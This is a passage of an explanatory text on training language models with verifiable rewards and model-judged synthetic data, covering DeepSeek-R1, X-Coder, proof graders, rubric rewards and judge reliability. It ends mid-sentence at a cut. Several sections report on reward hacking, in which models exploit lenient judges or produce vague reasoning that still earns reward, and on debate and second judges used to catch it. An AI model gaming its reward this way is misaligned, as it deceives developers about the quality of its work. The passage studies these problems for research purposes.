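Few problems come with a formal statement that Lean can check, but many have a known answer that a program can compare with the model's. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts such problems and receives a reward whenever an automatic check accepts the result. The check covers only the final answer or, for code, whether the program passes its tests. The model has to come up with the intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace.

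The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues described it in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in Nature in September 2025. Their preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, first appeared in January 2025 and gives more detail about the data.

### How R1-Zero learned from its own attempts

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, directly from a base model with 671 billion parameters. The training repeated these steps:

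1. The developers choose a question with a known answer, such as a competition problem whose answer is a number.
2. The model writes 16 attempts, each with a reasoning trace and an answer.
3. A program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. (A separate reward encourages the model to mark where its reasoning starts and stops.)
4. Each attempt gets an advantage, A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation), where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards.
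5. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. Two further terms in the formula limit how far the model can move at once.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.6. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.9, so a rare success has a much stronger effect than a common one.

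R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts at each question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Both scores are far above the average human competitor's, but they do not show that R1-Zero reasoned better than the best competitors.

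Guo and colleagues left out human-written reasoning for two reasons. They argued that a model that copies human examples cannot do better than them and may never find ways of reasoning that people do not use. They also thought that written solutions often omit useful steps, such as checking a result or going back after a mistake. During training, R1-Zero's traces grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, although nobody had given it worked examples of this.

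According to *DeepSeek-R1*, however, the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this training let the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

### RLVR as data generation

RLVR is a version of the loop of generating, selecting and training. The mathematics makes the connection clear. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model writes attempt y for question x, and let p be its probability of solving the question. Then p is the sum of π(y | x) over all the correct attempts. The direction in which training should move the model's parameters to raise p is

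∇p = p × E[∇ log π(y | x), given that y is correct]

The expectation on the right is exactly what imitation training would use on a dataset of only the model's correct attempts. The simplest form of RLVR therefore imitates selected synthetic data, weighted by how often the model succeeds. DeepSeek's method also pushes the model away from its wrong attempts. At each stage it generates new data with the latest model, which meets Silver and Sutton's demand that the source of data improve along with the learner.

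The correct attempts can also serve as an ordinary training dataset for other models. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek collected a few thousand of the correct ones and had people and a language model rewrite them in a more natural style. After training on only these examples, the base model scored 59.0% on AIME, which is below R1-Zero but a large gain from so few examples.

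DeepSeek then gave this model a round of RLVR and used the resulting model to generate a much larger dataset. For each question, it sampled several traces and kept only those with correct answers. For some questions that simple rules could not grade, another model compared the answer with a reference. DeepSeek also discarded traces that mixed languages or were otherwise hard to read. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly in mathematics and code, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks.

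The 800,000 examples average 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.3% as many as FineWeb-Edu. They helped train the final DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME. DeepSeek also trained several smaller models on R1's reasoning, and these did better than the ordinary assistant versions of the same models. This shows that the traces are good training data, but the smaller models were catching up with a larger one.

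### Turning long reasoning into short answers

A long trace can also yield a short solution. DeepSeek gave a language model the question and the full trace, and asked for a clear solution that added no new reasoning. One example in *DeepSeek-R1* asks for the positive integer n that makes √(n⁴ + 289) a whole number, after some work to reach that expression. The trace restates the problem, doubts a result that "seems too simplified", checks five earlier steps, and tries a pair of factors that leads nowhere. The short solution needs only a few lines:

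- If the square root is m, then (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289.
- The useful factors are 1 and 289, so m = 145 and n² = 144.
- The answer is n = 12.

A developer could train a model on only the question and the short solution. The model would learn to solve in a few lines what had taken pages of trial and error, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict the result of its search. For a problem no person had solved, the short solution would be better than any human demonstration.

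Without the long trace, though, a student model that could not have found the right factors by itself may learn little from seeing them. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared long and short traces for the same 200,000 programming problems. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 60.3% after training on the long traces and 43.1% after training on the short ones. Different teacher models wrote the two sets, so length may not explain the whole difference. The long traces also took longer to learn from. After three passes through the data instead of eight, the model scored 42.9% with the long traces and 35.0% with the short ones.

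### Problems the model never solves

A model trained with RLVR learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. All the rewards are then zero, so their mean is zero and every attempt has an advantage of zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that these are the problems a model most needs to learn from.

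If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries on average, the probability that 64 attempts include at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 tries, the probability is only 0.6%. With the 16 attempts that R1-Zero made, the probabilities are 15% and 0.16%. The developer would need about 6,900 attempts at the harder problem for an even chance of at least one success. At the average length of DeepSeek's examples, those attempts would total 37 million tokens.

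If the model gets all 16 attempts right, the advantages are again zero, so developers have to find problems that it solves sometimes but not always.

### Does RLVR add ability or make it more reliable?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it better at problems it could already solve occasionally. Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 measures how many it can solve in a large but practical number of tries.

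Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given few tries at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given more, often tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version when each had 128 tries.

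An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose RLVR raises a model's success rate on problem A from 5% to 60%, but lowers it on problem B from 2% to 0.05%. Average pass@1 rises from 3.5% to about 30%. But with 256 tries, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves A and has only a 12% chance of solving B.

Some of the base models' successes could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of the 25 hard questions it answered correctly, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test. They also found that the trained models' traces were already probable under the base models. They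 concluded that the RLVR methods of the time made good reasoning more likely but did not create new kinds of reasoning, whereas distillation from a stronger teacher could.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), the best-known reply, trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks, and with measures to keep its outputs varied. The paper reported that the trained model beat its starting model at many values of k, including on some tasks the starting model never solved. If so, the limit Yue and colleagues found may come partly from short training on a narrow set of problems.

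Cai and colleagues tested a different remedy. They gave each model 256 tries at every training problem to find those it rarely or never solved. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near the edge of the model's ability, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then used RLVR on a larger set. Across five models, average pass@256 on mathematics tests rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

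This result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary RLVR adds little at large k and that teachers can add more. But it also shows that the limit is not fixed, because a little outside help with the hardest problems can make many others available for practice. One would expect this from Amin and colleagues' theorem about loops with an outside source. The difficulty in producing data better than human work is that the best model has no stronger teacher.

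In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which of a trained model's choices account for its higher score. They compared a base model with four billion parameters to a copy trained with RLVR. On 120 AIME problems, the base model was right 10.0% of the time and the trained model 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice whenever the two models had different first choices for the next token. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens but raised the score to 18.4%, which is about 90% of the improvement from full use of the trained model.

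Each borrowed token affects everything the base model writes after it, so a few changes can redirect a whole solution. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, was alone enough to raise its score to 13.2%. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model checks itself, lowered the score to 4.5%. Keeping the same opening but replacing the borrowed tokens with the base model's own first choices gave a score of only 14.7%. The trained model had therefore learned something about which step to take at particular moments, beyond using a few stock phrases or choosing less randomly.

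In a separate run, the researchers allowed many more tries per problem:

| Tries per problem | Base model | After RLVR | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base model caught up at 256 tries, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The mixture of the two models solved the most problems, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues conclude that the choices a model learns through RLVR can be more valuable than its own pass@256 suggests. They also say their results do not show that RLVR creates reasoning the base model could never have produced.

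For short training runs, the evidence favours the view that RLVR mainly makes existing ability more reliable. This can still help a developer make better data, because a model may be capable of producing a correct solution but do so far too rarely to be useful. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct proof, given enough tries. If training raises the success rate on a kind of problem from one in 10,000 to one in 100, a developer can start collecting solutions that were previously too rare. But a developer who can run hundreds of tries per problem may get correct solutions to more problems from the base model, or from a mixture of the two models, than from the RLVR-trained model alone, because RLVR can make a model's solutions less varied.

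### Synthetic problems with voted answers

RLVR also needs a supply of problems with reliable answers. Wu and colleagues tested whether models could write both. They trained models called X-Coder for competitive programming, in which a contestant writes a short program that must solve a puzzle quickly, and used no human-written problems, solutions or tests directly. They made the data in five steps:

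1. A model extracted ideas, such as types of algorithm, from 10,000 existing pieces of code. Another model combined these ideas into new problems.
2. A model wrote test inputs for each problem, including unusual and very large ones.
3. Strong reasoning models wrote several candidate programs.
4. The researchers ran every program on every input and took the most common output as the correct one.
5. They kept the program that agreed best with these outputs, giving more weight to difficult tests and confirming the choice on tests they had held back.

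If five of eight programs return 12 for an input and three return 11, the expected output becomes 12. On existing problems with known outputs, a vote among eight programs was right 94.7% of the time. As with the chess moves, the vote can fail when the models make the same mistake. When people checked 150 of the new problems, they found that 12.7% of the voted outputs and 12.7% of the chosen programs were wrong, a higher rate than the test on existing problems suggested.

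Voting still helped. With 64,000 problems, a model trained on the selected programs scored 53.4% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, while one trained on unselected programs scored 47.0%.

As the number of problems grew from 32,000 to 200,000, the score rose from 43.7% to 62.7%. The paper's main results give 60.3% for a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 200,000 problems, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. New problems helped more than extra solutions to old ones, since 64,000 problems with one solution each did better than 16,000 problems with four. RLVR on another 40,000 problems then raised the seven-billion-parameter model from 60.3% to 62.9%, so most of the improvement came from imitating the stronger models' solutions.

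Wu and colleagues also compared their data with a large dataset built on human-written problems, using about the same number of training tokens:

| Training data | Overall score | Score on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| 28,000 human problems, about 26 solutions each | 53.6% | 21.8% |
| 25,000 synthetic problems, 8 solutions each | 52.5% | 27.7% |
| 200,000 synthetic problems, 1 solution each | 60.3% | 37.8% |

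With a similar number of problems, the synthetic data was slightly worse overall but better on hard problems. Its clear advantage came from making many more problems, which improves quantity and coverage more than quality.

One of the filters also limits how difficult the problems can be. Wu and colleagues discarded every problem on which OpenAI's GPT-5 failed completely, about 37% of the total, because they suspected that most were unclear or badly specified. That is reasonable for training a small model, but it would also have removed any sound problems that were too hard for GPT-5, the ones a developer of a stronger model would most want to keep.

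### A model that sets its own tasks

X-Coder's problems came from other models and did not adapt to the learner. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model both sets the tasks and solves them. The model writes a short Python program and an input for it, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output without running the program. In other versions, it has to find an input that produces a given output, or work out the program from examples of what it does.

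The model also receives a reward for setting good tasks. The reward is one minus its success rate on the task, or zero if it never solves the task. It is therefore 0.75 for a task that the model solves in two of eight attempts, and zero for one that it always solves. This favours tasks that are hard but possible, so the difficulty can rise with the model's ability, as it does in self-play. Zhao and colleagues reported gains on ordinary mathematics and programming tests, although the reinforcement learning used no human-written problems.

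Running the code provides the outside signal that a closed loop lacks, and it does not depend on agreement among models, as X-Coder's vote does. But it shows only what a program does, not whether a model can learn anything useful from the task. A model could earn the same reward for a needlessly convoluted program as for one that requires a new idea.

### Correct answers with poor reasoning

A check on the final answer accepts any trace that ends correctly, even if the reasoning is wrong. How often bad reasoning passes depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose a model reasons correctly in 10% of its attempts and guesses at random in the rest. With four options, it is right in 10% + 90% × 25% = 32.5% of attempts, so fewer than a third of the accepted traces are sound. On an AIME problem, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, a guess is almost never right, so about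 99% of the accepted traces would be sound. DeepSeek's training questions included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no good way to check them.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what RLVR does to the traces themselves. They trained a model with three billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle and asked two questions about its reasoning:

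- Does the reasoning affect the answer? They cut each trace off at different points and measured how much this changed the probability of the final answer. If a model gives its answer a probability of 95% before it starts reasoning and 96% afterwards, the reasoning has had almost no effect.
- Is the reasoning clear enough to follow? They removed the answer from the trace and asked another model to work it out, both with and without seeing the original question. If the reasoning is sufficient, the second model should give the same answer both times.

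Accuracy generally improved, but the reasoning had less effect on the answer in 19 of the 40 tasks and became less clear in 17. In one task, which required rearranging a grid of numbers, the traces shrank to vague plans that did not carry out the steps. Where the traces scored low on both measures, models trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better. Both measures reliably improved only in tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, perhaps because the model could not have learned those tasks without reasoning.

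The models were small and the tasks were mostly short puzzles, so the same problem may be less common on long mathematics questions, where a model has to work through many steps. But a model trained on traces like these, with vague plans followed by correct answers, would learn to write vague plans and might not learn the shortcut that produced the answers.

Yu and colleagues found that both measures improved when they trained the model on a small number of good traces before RLVR, or when they added rewards for reasoning that affects the answer and that another model can follow. The extra rewards did not reduce accuracy. DeepSeek had to add a similar reward to stop its model from mixing languages, and Guo and colleagues report that this slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier to read.

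## Data judged by models where no checker exists

Much of what people ask of language models has no answer key. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56% of real use is open-ended tasks such as advice, explanations and creative writing. A proof in ordinary prose has no final number to compare, and nobody can run a test suite on an essay or a research plan. Developers generating and selecting data for such tasks therefore need a person or a model to judge the data, and they usually use a model because people are slow and expensive.

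### The generation-verification gap

A model can learn from its own judgments only if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. The generation-verification gap measures this difference. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as

gap = J(answers the judge selects) − J(all answers)

where J is the average quality. If 40% of a model's answers are correct, and 52% of those it selects are correct, the gap is 12 percentage points. The relative gap divides this by the room left for improvement, here 60 points, which gives 20%. A judge that selects at random has a gap of zero, and one that favours wrong answers has a negative gap.

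Song and colleagues had base models from several families answer each question 128 times and grade their own answers, then used the known correct answers to check the ones selected by grade. On school and competition mathematics, the relative gap in accuracy between the selected answers and the full set grew steadily with the computation used to train the model, at least under the more reliable grading methods. The smallest models gained nothing under most grading methods.

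On trivia questions the gap was below one percentage point for every model tested, presumably because a model that has not learned a fact cannot recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve, only the largest models benefited. Selection raised the accuracy of Qwen2 72B, an Alibaba model, from 9% to 26%, while smaller models in the same family gained almost nothing. A task that is easy to check in principle can therefore still be too hard for a particular model to check.

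When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models had selected, the gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The models also solved fewer problems than before when given many tries, a loss of variety that researchers have seen in RLVR too.

Motwani and colleagues had two small Qwen models each write several stories for a prompt, compare every pair, and select the story that won most often. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, acting as an outside judge, preferred the selected stories to ordinary ones more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of stories per prompt and was greater for the larger model. This shows that the small models' preferences partly agree with GPT-5.2's, which may differ from those of human readers.

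### Training a model to grade proofs

Developers can also widen the gap by training the judge. In November 2025, DeepSeek described a system that does this for mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, observed that models trained only to get the right final answer often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. They trained a grader in three steps:

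1. They collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs and had an earlier model write solutions.
2. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and one with a fatal error got 0.
3. A model read each proof, listed its errors and gave a score. Its reward was 1 − |its score − the expert's score|.

The grader can receive this reward in full without finding the real error. If a proof fails at step 7 and the grader wrongly faults step 3 instead, its score of 0 is still correct. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians rate the grader's reports and trained a second model, the "meta-verifier", to imitate those ratings. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that a report with invented errors received little.

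The average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The ratings came from the same meta-verifier used to train the grader, so some of the rise may reflect the meta-verifier's biases.

### From the grader to a better prover

Shao and colleagues next trained a prover, using the grader's score as its reward. A model that writes a proof and assesses it in one go tends to call it correct, even when a separate grader easily finds the flaws. So they required the prover to add an assessment of its own proof, and set the reward to

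0.76 × (grader's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the prover's own score) × (quality of its assessment)

If the grader gives a proof 0, the prover receives 0.24 if it also scored the proof 0 and correctly explained why, and nothing if it claimed full marks. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1, so the prover does best by finding and fixing errors before finishing.

As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, and the grader needed new training examples. At first, people labelled these with the grader's help. Later, Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by having the grader read each proof many times and the meta-verifier check every error it reported. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed reports supported, or full marks if no reported error was confirmed. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training,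 automatic labels replaced all human labels.

The procedure needs both the repeated readings and the second check. If one reading has a 10% chance of catching a subtle error, 64 independent readings will catch it at least once 99.9% of the time. But if each reading also has a 5% chance of inventing an error, about 96% of sound proofs will receive at least one false complaint. The second check removes these false complaints, but neither step helps with an error that the grader never notices.

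To solve the hardest competition problems, the prover wrote 64 proofs of each, graded every proof 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the final proofs:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

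The first two scores are at gold-medal level. The Putnam proofs scored 118 out of 120, better than any human contestant's work, the best of which scored 90. Professional mathematicians can also solve these problems, given unlimited time. The first round alone took 4,096 gradings per problem.

Shao and colleagues also report that their prover beat GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems with one attempt at each proof. They scored that comparison with their own grader and had trained the prover to get high scores from that grader, so the competition results are much better evidence.

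### Rubrics for medical answers and research plans

In other fields, developers often give the judge a rubric, like those that paid experts write. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, guided by reference answers. Each rubric had 7 to 20 yes-or-no items. In one version, an answer's reward was the total weight of the items it satisfied, divided by the weight of all the items.

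A rubric for a question about chest pain might have four items. The answer should advise calling an ambulance (essential, weight 1.0), ask how long the pain has lasted (important, 0.7), avoid suggesting that the patient drive (a pitfall, 0.9) and use plain language (optional, 0.3). An answer that does everything except ask about the duration scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. Another version, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10, did slightly better.

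Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of training a model with seven billion parameters on 3,500 medical conversations. They tested it on others from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics by physicians:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
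| Rubrics by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Imitating the experts gave the lowest score, so on this test the model learned more from rewards for its own attempts than from the expert answers. But HealthBench grades with rubrics, which favours models trained with rubrics. In the paper's main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench answers. The result on GPQA is more trustworthy because its multiple-choice questions have known answers. There, training with rubrics beat training on marks without a rubric by at most 7% in relative terms, compared with 31% on HealthBench.

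*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) applied the method to research plans. A model extracted research goals and rubrics from published papers, and a frozen copy of the starting model graded new plans with those rubrics. Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the starting model's for 70% of the goals, and approved 84% of the rubrics. They judged the plans without seeing them carried out, and did not compare them with plans by human researchers.

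### Why harder tasks need better judges

As in the first section's example, a judge of fixed accuracy selects much worse data when good answers are rarer. If the judge accepts 95% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, selection multiplies the ratio of good to bad answers by 0.95/0.05 = 19. That raises the share of good answers to 68% if it starts at 10%, but only to 16% if it starts at 1%.

The last column shows how few bad answers the judge could accept if the developer wanted 90% of the selected data to be good:

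| Good candidates | Good data after selection | Bad answers the judge may accept for 90% good data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.011% |

Each time the generator's success rate falls tenfold, the judge must accept about a tenth as many bad answers to keep the same share of good ones in the selected data. A developer with plenty of candidates can partly achieve this by using a stricter judge, even if it rejects most good answers. If 1% of candidates are good, a judge that accepts 20% of good answers and 0.1% of bad ones would raise the good share to 67%. However, the selected answers may be the ones whose quality is easiest to recognise.

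The errors can also become harder to spot. Song and colleagues found that, with the same judge, the gap shrank as the generator got stronger. Even with a rubric, current judges are far from the accuracy in the table. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several judges with the majority view of three leading models. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit on 10% of all rubric items in medicine and 20% in science, and GPT-5 on about 4% in both. These percentages include items that the answers met, so they understate how often a judge credits an item that an answer has failed.

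### Training against an imperfect judge

The calculation above assumes that the generator's answers do not depend on the judge's mistakes. During reinforcement learning they do, because training raises the probability of any answer the judge rewards, including those it rewards by mistake. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first systematic measurement of what happens when a language model is optimised against an imperfect judge. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues treated one model's scores as the true scores. They trained other models, the proxies, to predict that model's preferences, and then optimised a language model against the proxies. The true score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

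Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. It is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K measures how far optimisation moves the model from its starting point. Once K passes log M, pushing further brings no more gain and risks doing harm. Collecting more comparisons helps slowly. Going from a thousand to a million doubles log M, so it raises the largest possible gain by only about 41%. The formula fitted well in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, although these also used a model's scores as the truth.

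Rubrics do not remove the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and again with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI. Every 25 steps, they looked at the rubric items for which the judge had newly started to give credit, and counted those that all three models on a separate panel rejected:

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
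|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weaker judge, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The most common grading mistake was giving credit for an item with two requirements when the answer met only one.

A better judge cannot make up for an incomplete rubric. Even when a model was trained with the stronger judge, models that graded with the rubric preferred its answers, while models that graded without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for medical consultations, where coverage rose by 5 points but appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half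 its starting level. The harm depends on the task, however, since two judges without rubrics both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing.

Reward hacking can be hard to notice by reading the answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), reinforcement learning easily exploited models that judged school mathematics without worked examples, and the answers they wrongly accepted were ordinary wrong solutions. Having the judge reason before it scores helps somewhat. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that small judges of this kind raised peak performance and made the decline less severe, but did not prevent it.

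A developer can use a second judge to look for reward hacking. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the model every 20 steps. If the stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's rise, that is a sign of reward hacking, because a constant difference in generosity between the judges cannot make their scores move in opposite directions.

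Motwani and colleagues instead keep changing what the judge rewards. They found that training on one criterion, such as plot coherence, improved stories overall for about 100 steps and then made them worse. Their method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps and gives it half the weight. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares stories in pairs instead of scoring them. Stories had stopped improving within a few hundred steps with a fixed rubric and scores, but they kept improving for more than 1,000 steps with this method.

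Three professional annotators preferred the new stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that a model can improve at writing without a stronger teacher. But the trained model had only four billion parameters, and in 72% of comparisons GPT-5.2 still preferred stories by a 14-billion-parameter model without this training. The method has not yet been shown to improve on the best available writing.

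### Judges with the same blind spots

Adding a second judge improves selection only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose 1% of candidate answers are good, and each judge accepts 95% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. Filtering with one judge produces data that is 16% good. If the judges' errors are independent, keeping only the answers both accept lets through 0.25% of bad answers and raises the good share to 78%. If both judges accept exactly the same answers, the share stays at 16%.

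Mahmoud and colleagues found signs that models' grading errors overlap. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind of mistake were nearly the same. The two models may still have made those mistakes on different answers, so the similar proportions don't show how often both misgrade the same answer. Song and colleagues found that even one model can provide partly independent checks if asked in different ways. For Qwen2 72B, each grading method alone gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three raised it to 3.7.

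Models also tend to rate their own work highly. When Song and colleagues asked models to mark their own answers out of 10, the most common mark from every model was 10. That could be general leniency, since the models did not mark anyone else's answers for comparison. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers more direct evidence of bias towards related models. A judge from the same family as the training judge also scored the medical answers as worse, but by a smaller margin than unrelated judges did. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* that using language models to score or filter data introduces model-specific biases.

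If a developer selects data with one model and tests the result with a closely related one, both can miss the same errors. Repeating the selection and retraining makes this worse, because the retrained model drifts towards whatever its verifier favours. Yi and colleagues proved this drift in a simpler setting.

### Can a weaker judge supervise a stronger model?

A developer with the most capable model available has no stronger judge to use. OpenAI studied an early version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Its researchers trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then compared the larger model with a copy trained on correct labels, using the measure

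performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the small teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half when it was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. Adding a term to the training objective that favored GPT-4's own confident answers brought it close to GPT-3.5. GPT-4 recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

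The student can beat its teacher because it already has most of the ability from earlier training and uses the labels mainly to identify which task to perform. The method is therefore more promising for drawing out what a strong model knows than for teaching it something new. If training continues too long, the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with theory and experiments, and concludes that the quality of the weak model is also one of the main limits.

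Weaker judges are also unreliable at selecting answers. When Song and colleagues had smaller models judge larger models' answers, the selected answers were not always better than the rest. But a stronger generator does not necessarily exploit a weak judge faster. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The share of wrong credits started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, much as it had for the seven-billion-parameter model.

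Debate is a way to help a weaker judge. One model proposes an answer, a critic argues against it, and the judge decides after reading both. A judge might overlook a false step in a 40-line solution but could confirm the error once the critic points to line 23. DeepSeek's meta-verifier also works because checking a reported error is easier than finding one.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested this on mathematics problems with known answers. The judge did not rely on these answers, but the researchers used them to measure its mistakes. A model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash learned from the verdicts of a weaker judge, Flash Lite, and quickly learned to exploit it when there was no critic. When a critic was added, the judge stayed accurate throughout training, and the model recovered 45% of the performance gap at its best and kept the improvement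 for many more steps.

The critic, too, can exploit the judge by persuading it that a sound step is wrong. According to the paper, debate training may degenerate into such exploitation unless developers constrain the players and keep their training balanced.

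## Testing whether generated data is better than human data

Benchmark scores may not show whether a generated dataset is better than anything people have written. A developer can train a model on the data and see whether it scores higher, but people write most benchmarks and their answer keys. Cunningham points out that such a test may not detect an answer better than the one in the key.

For some tasks, the human answer is right by definition. A sentence means what people take it to mean, so a model can be more consistent than one careless reader but can't be more correct than readers in general. For other tasks, such as naming the animal in a photo, the answer key records someone's opinion about a fact, and that opinion can be wrong. Cunningham suggests two ways to avoid such errors in image recognition. The tester can take new photos, and so know what was in front of the camera, or blur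 photos that people have already labelled. The labels would still be reliable even if nobody could make out some of the blurred photos.

Few benchmarks work like this. In 2026, audits of three well-known ones found far more errors than their developers had expected.

### Three audits

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code as it was before a programmer fixed it, then writes a patch (a change to the code). A program checks the patch by running hidden tests, many of them written for the human fix. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

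OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second look at 138 of the 500, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

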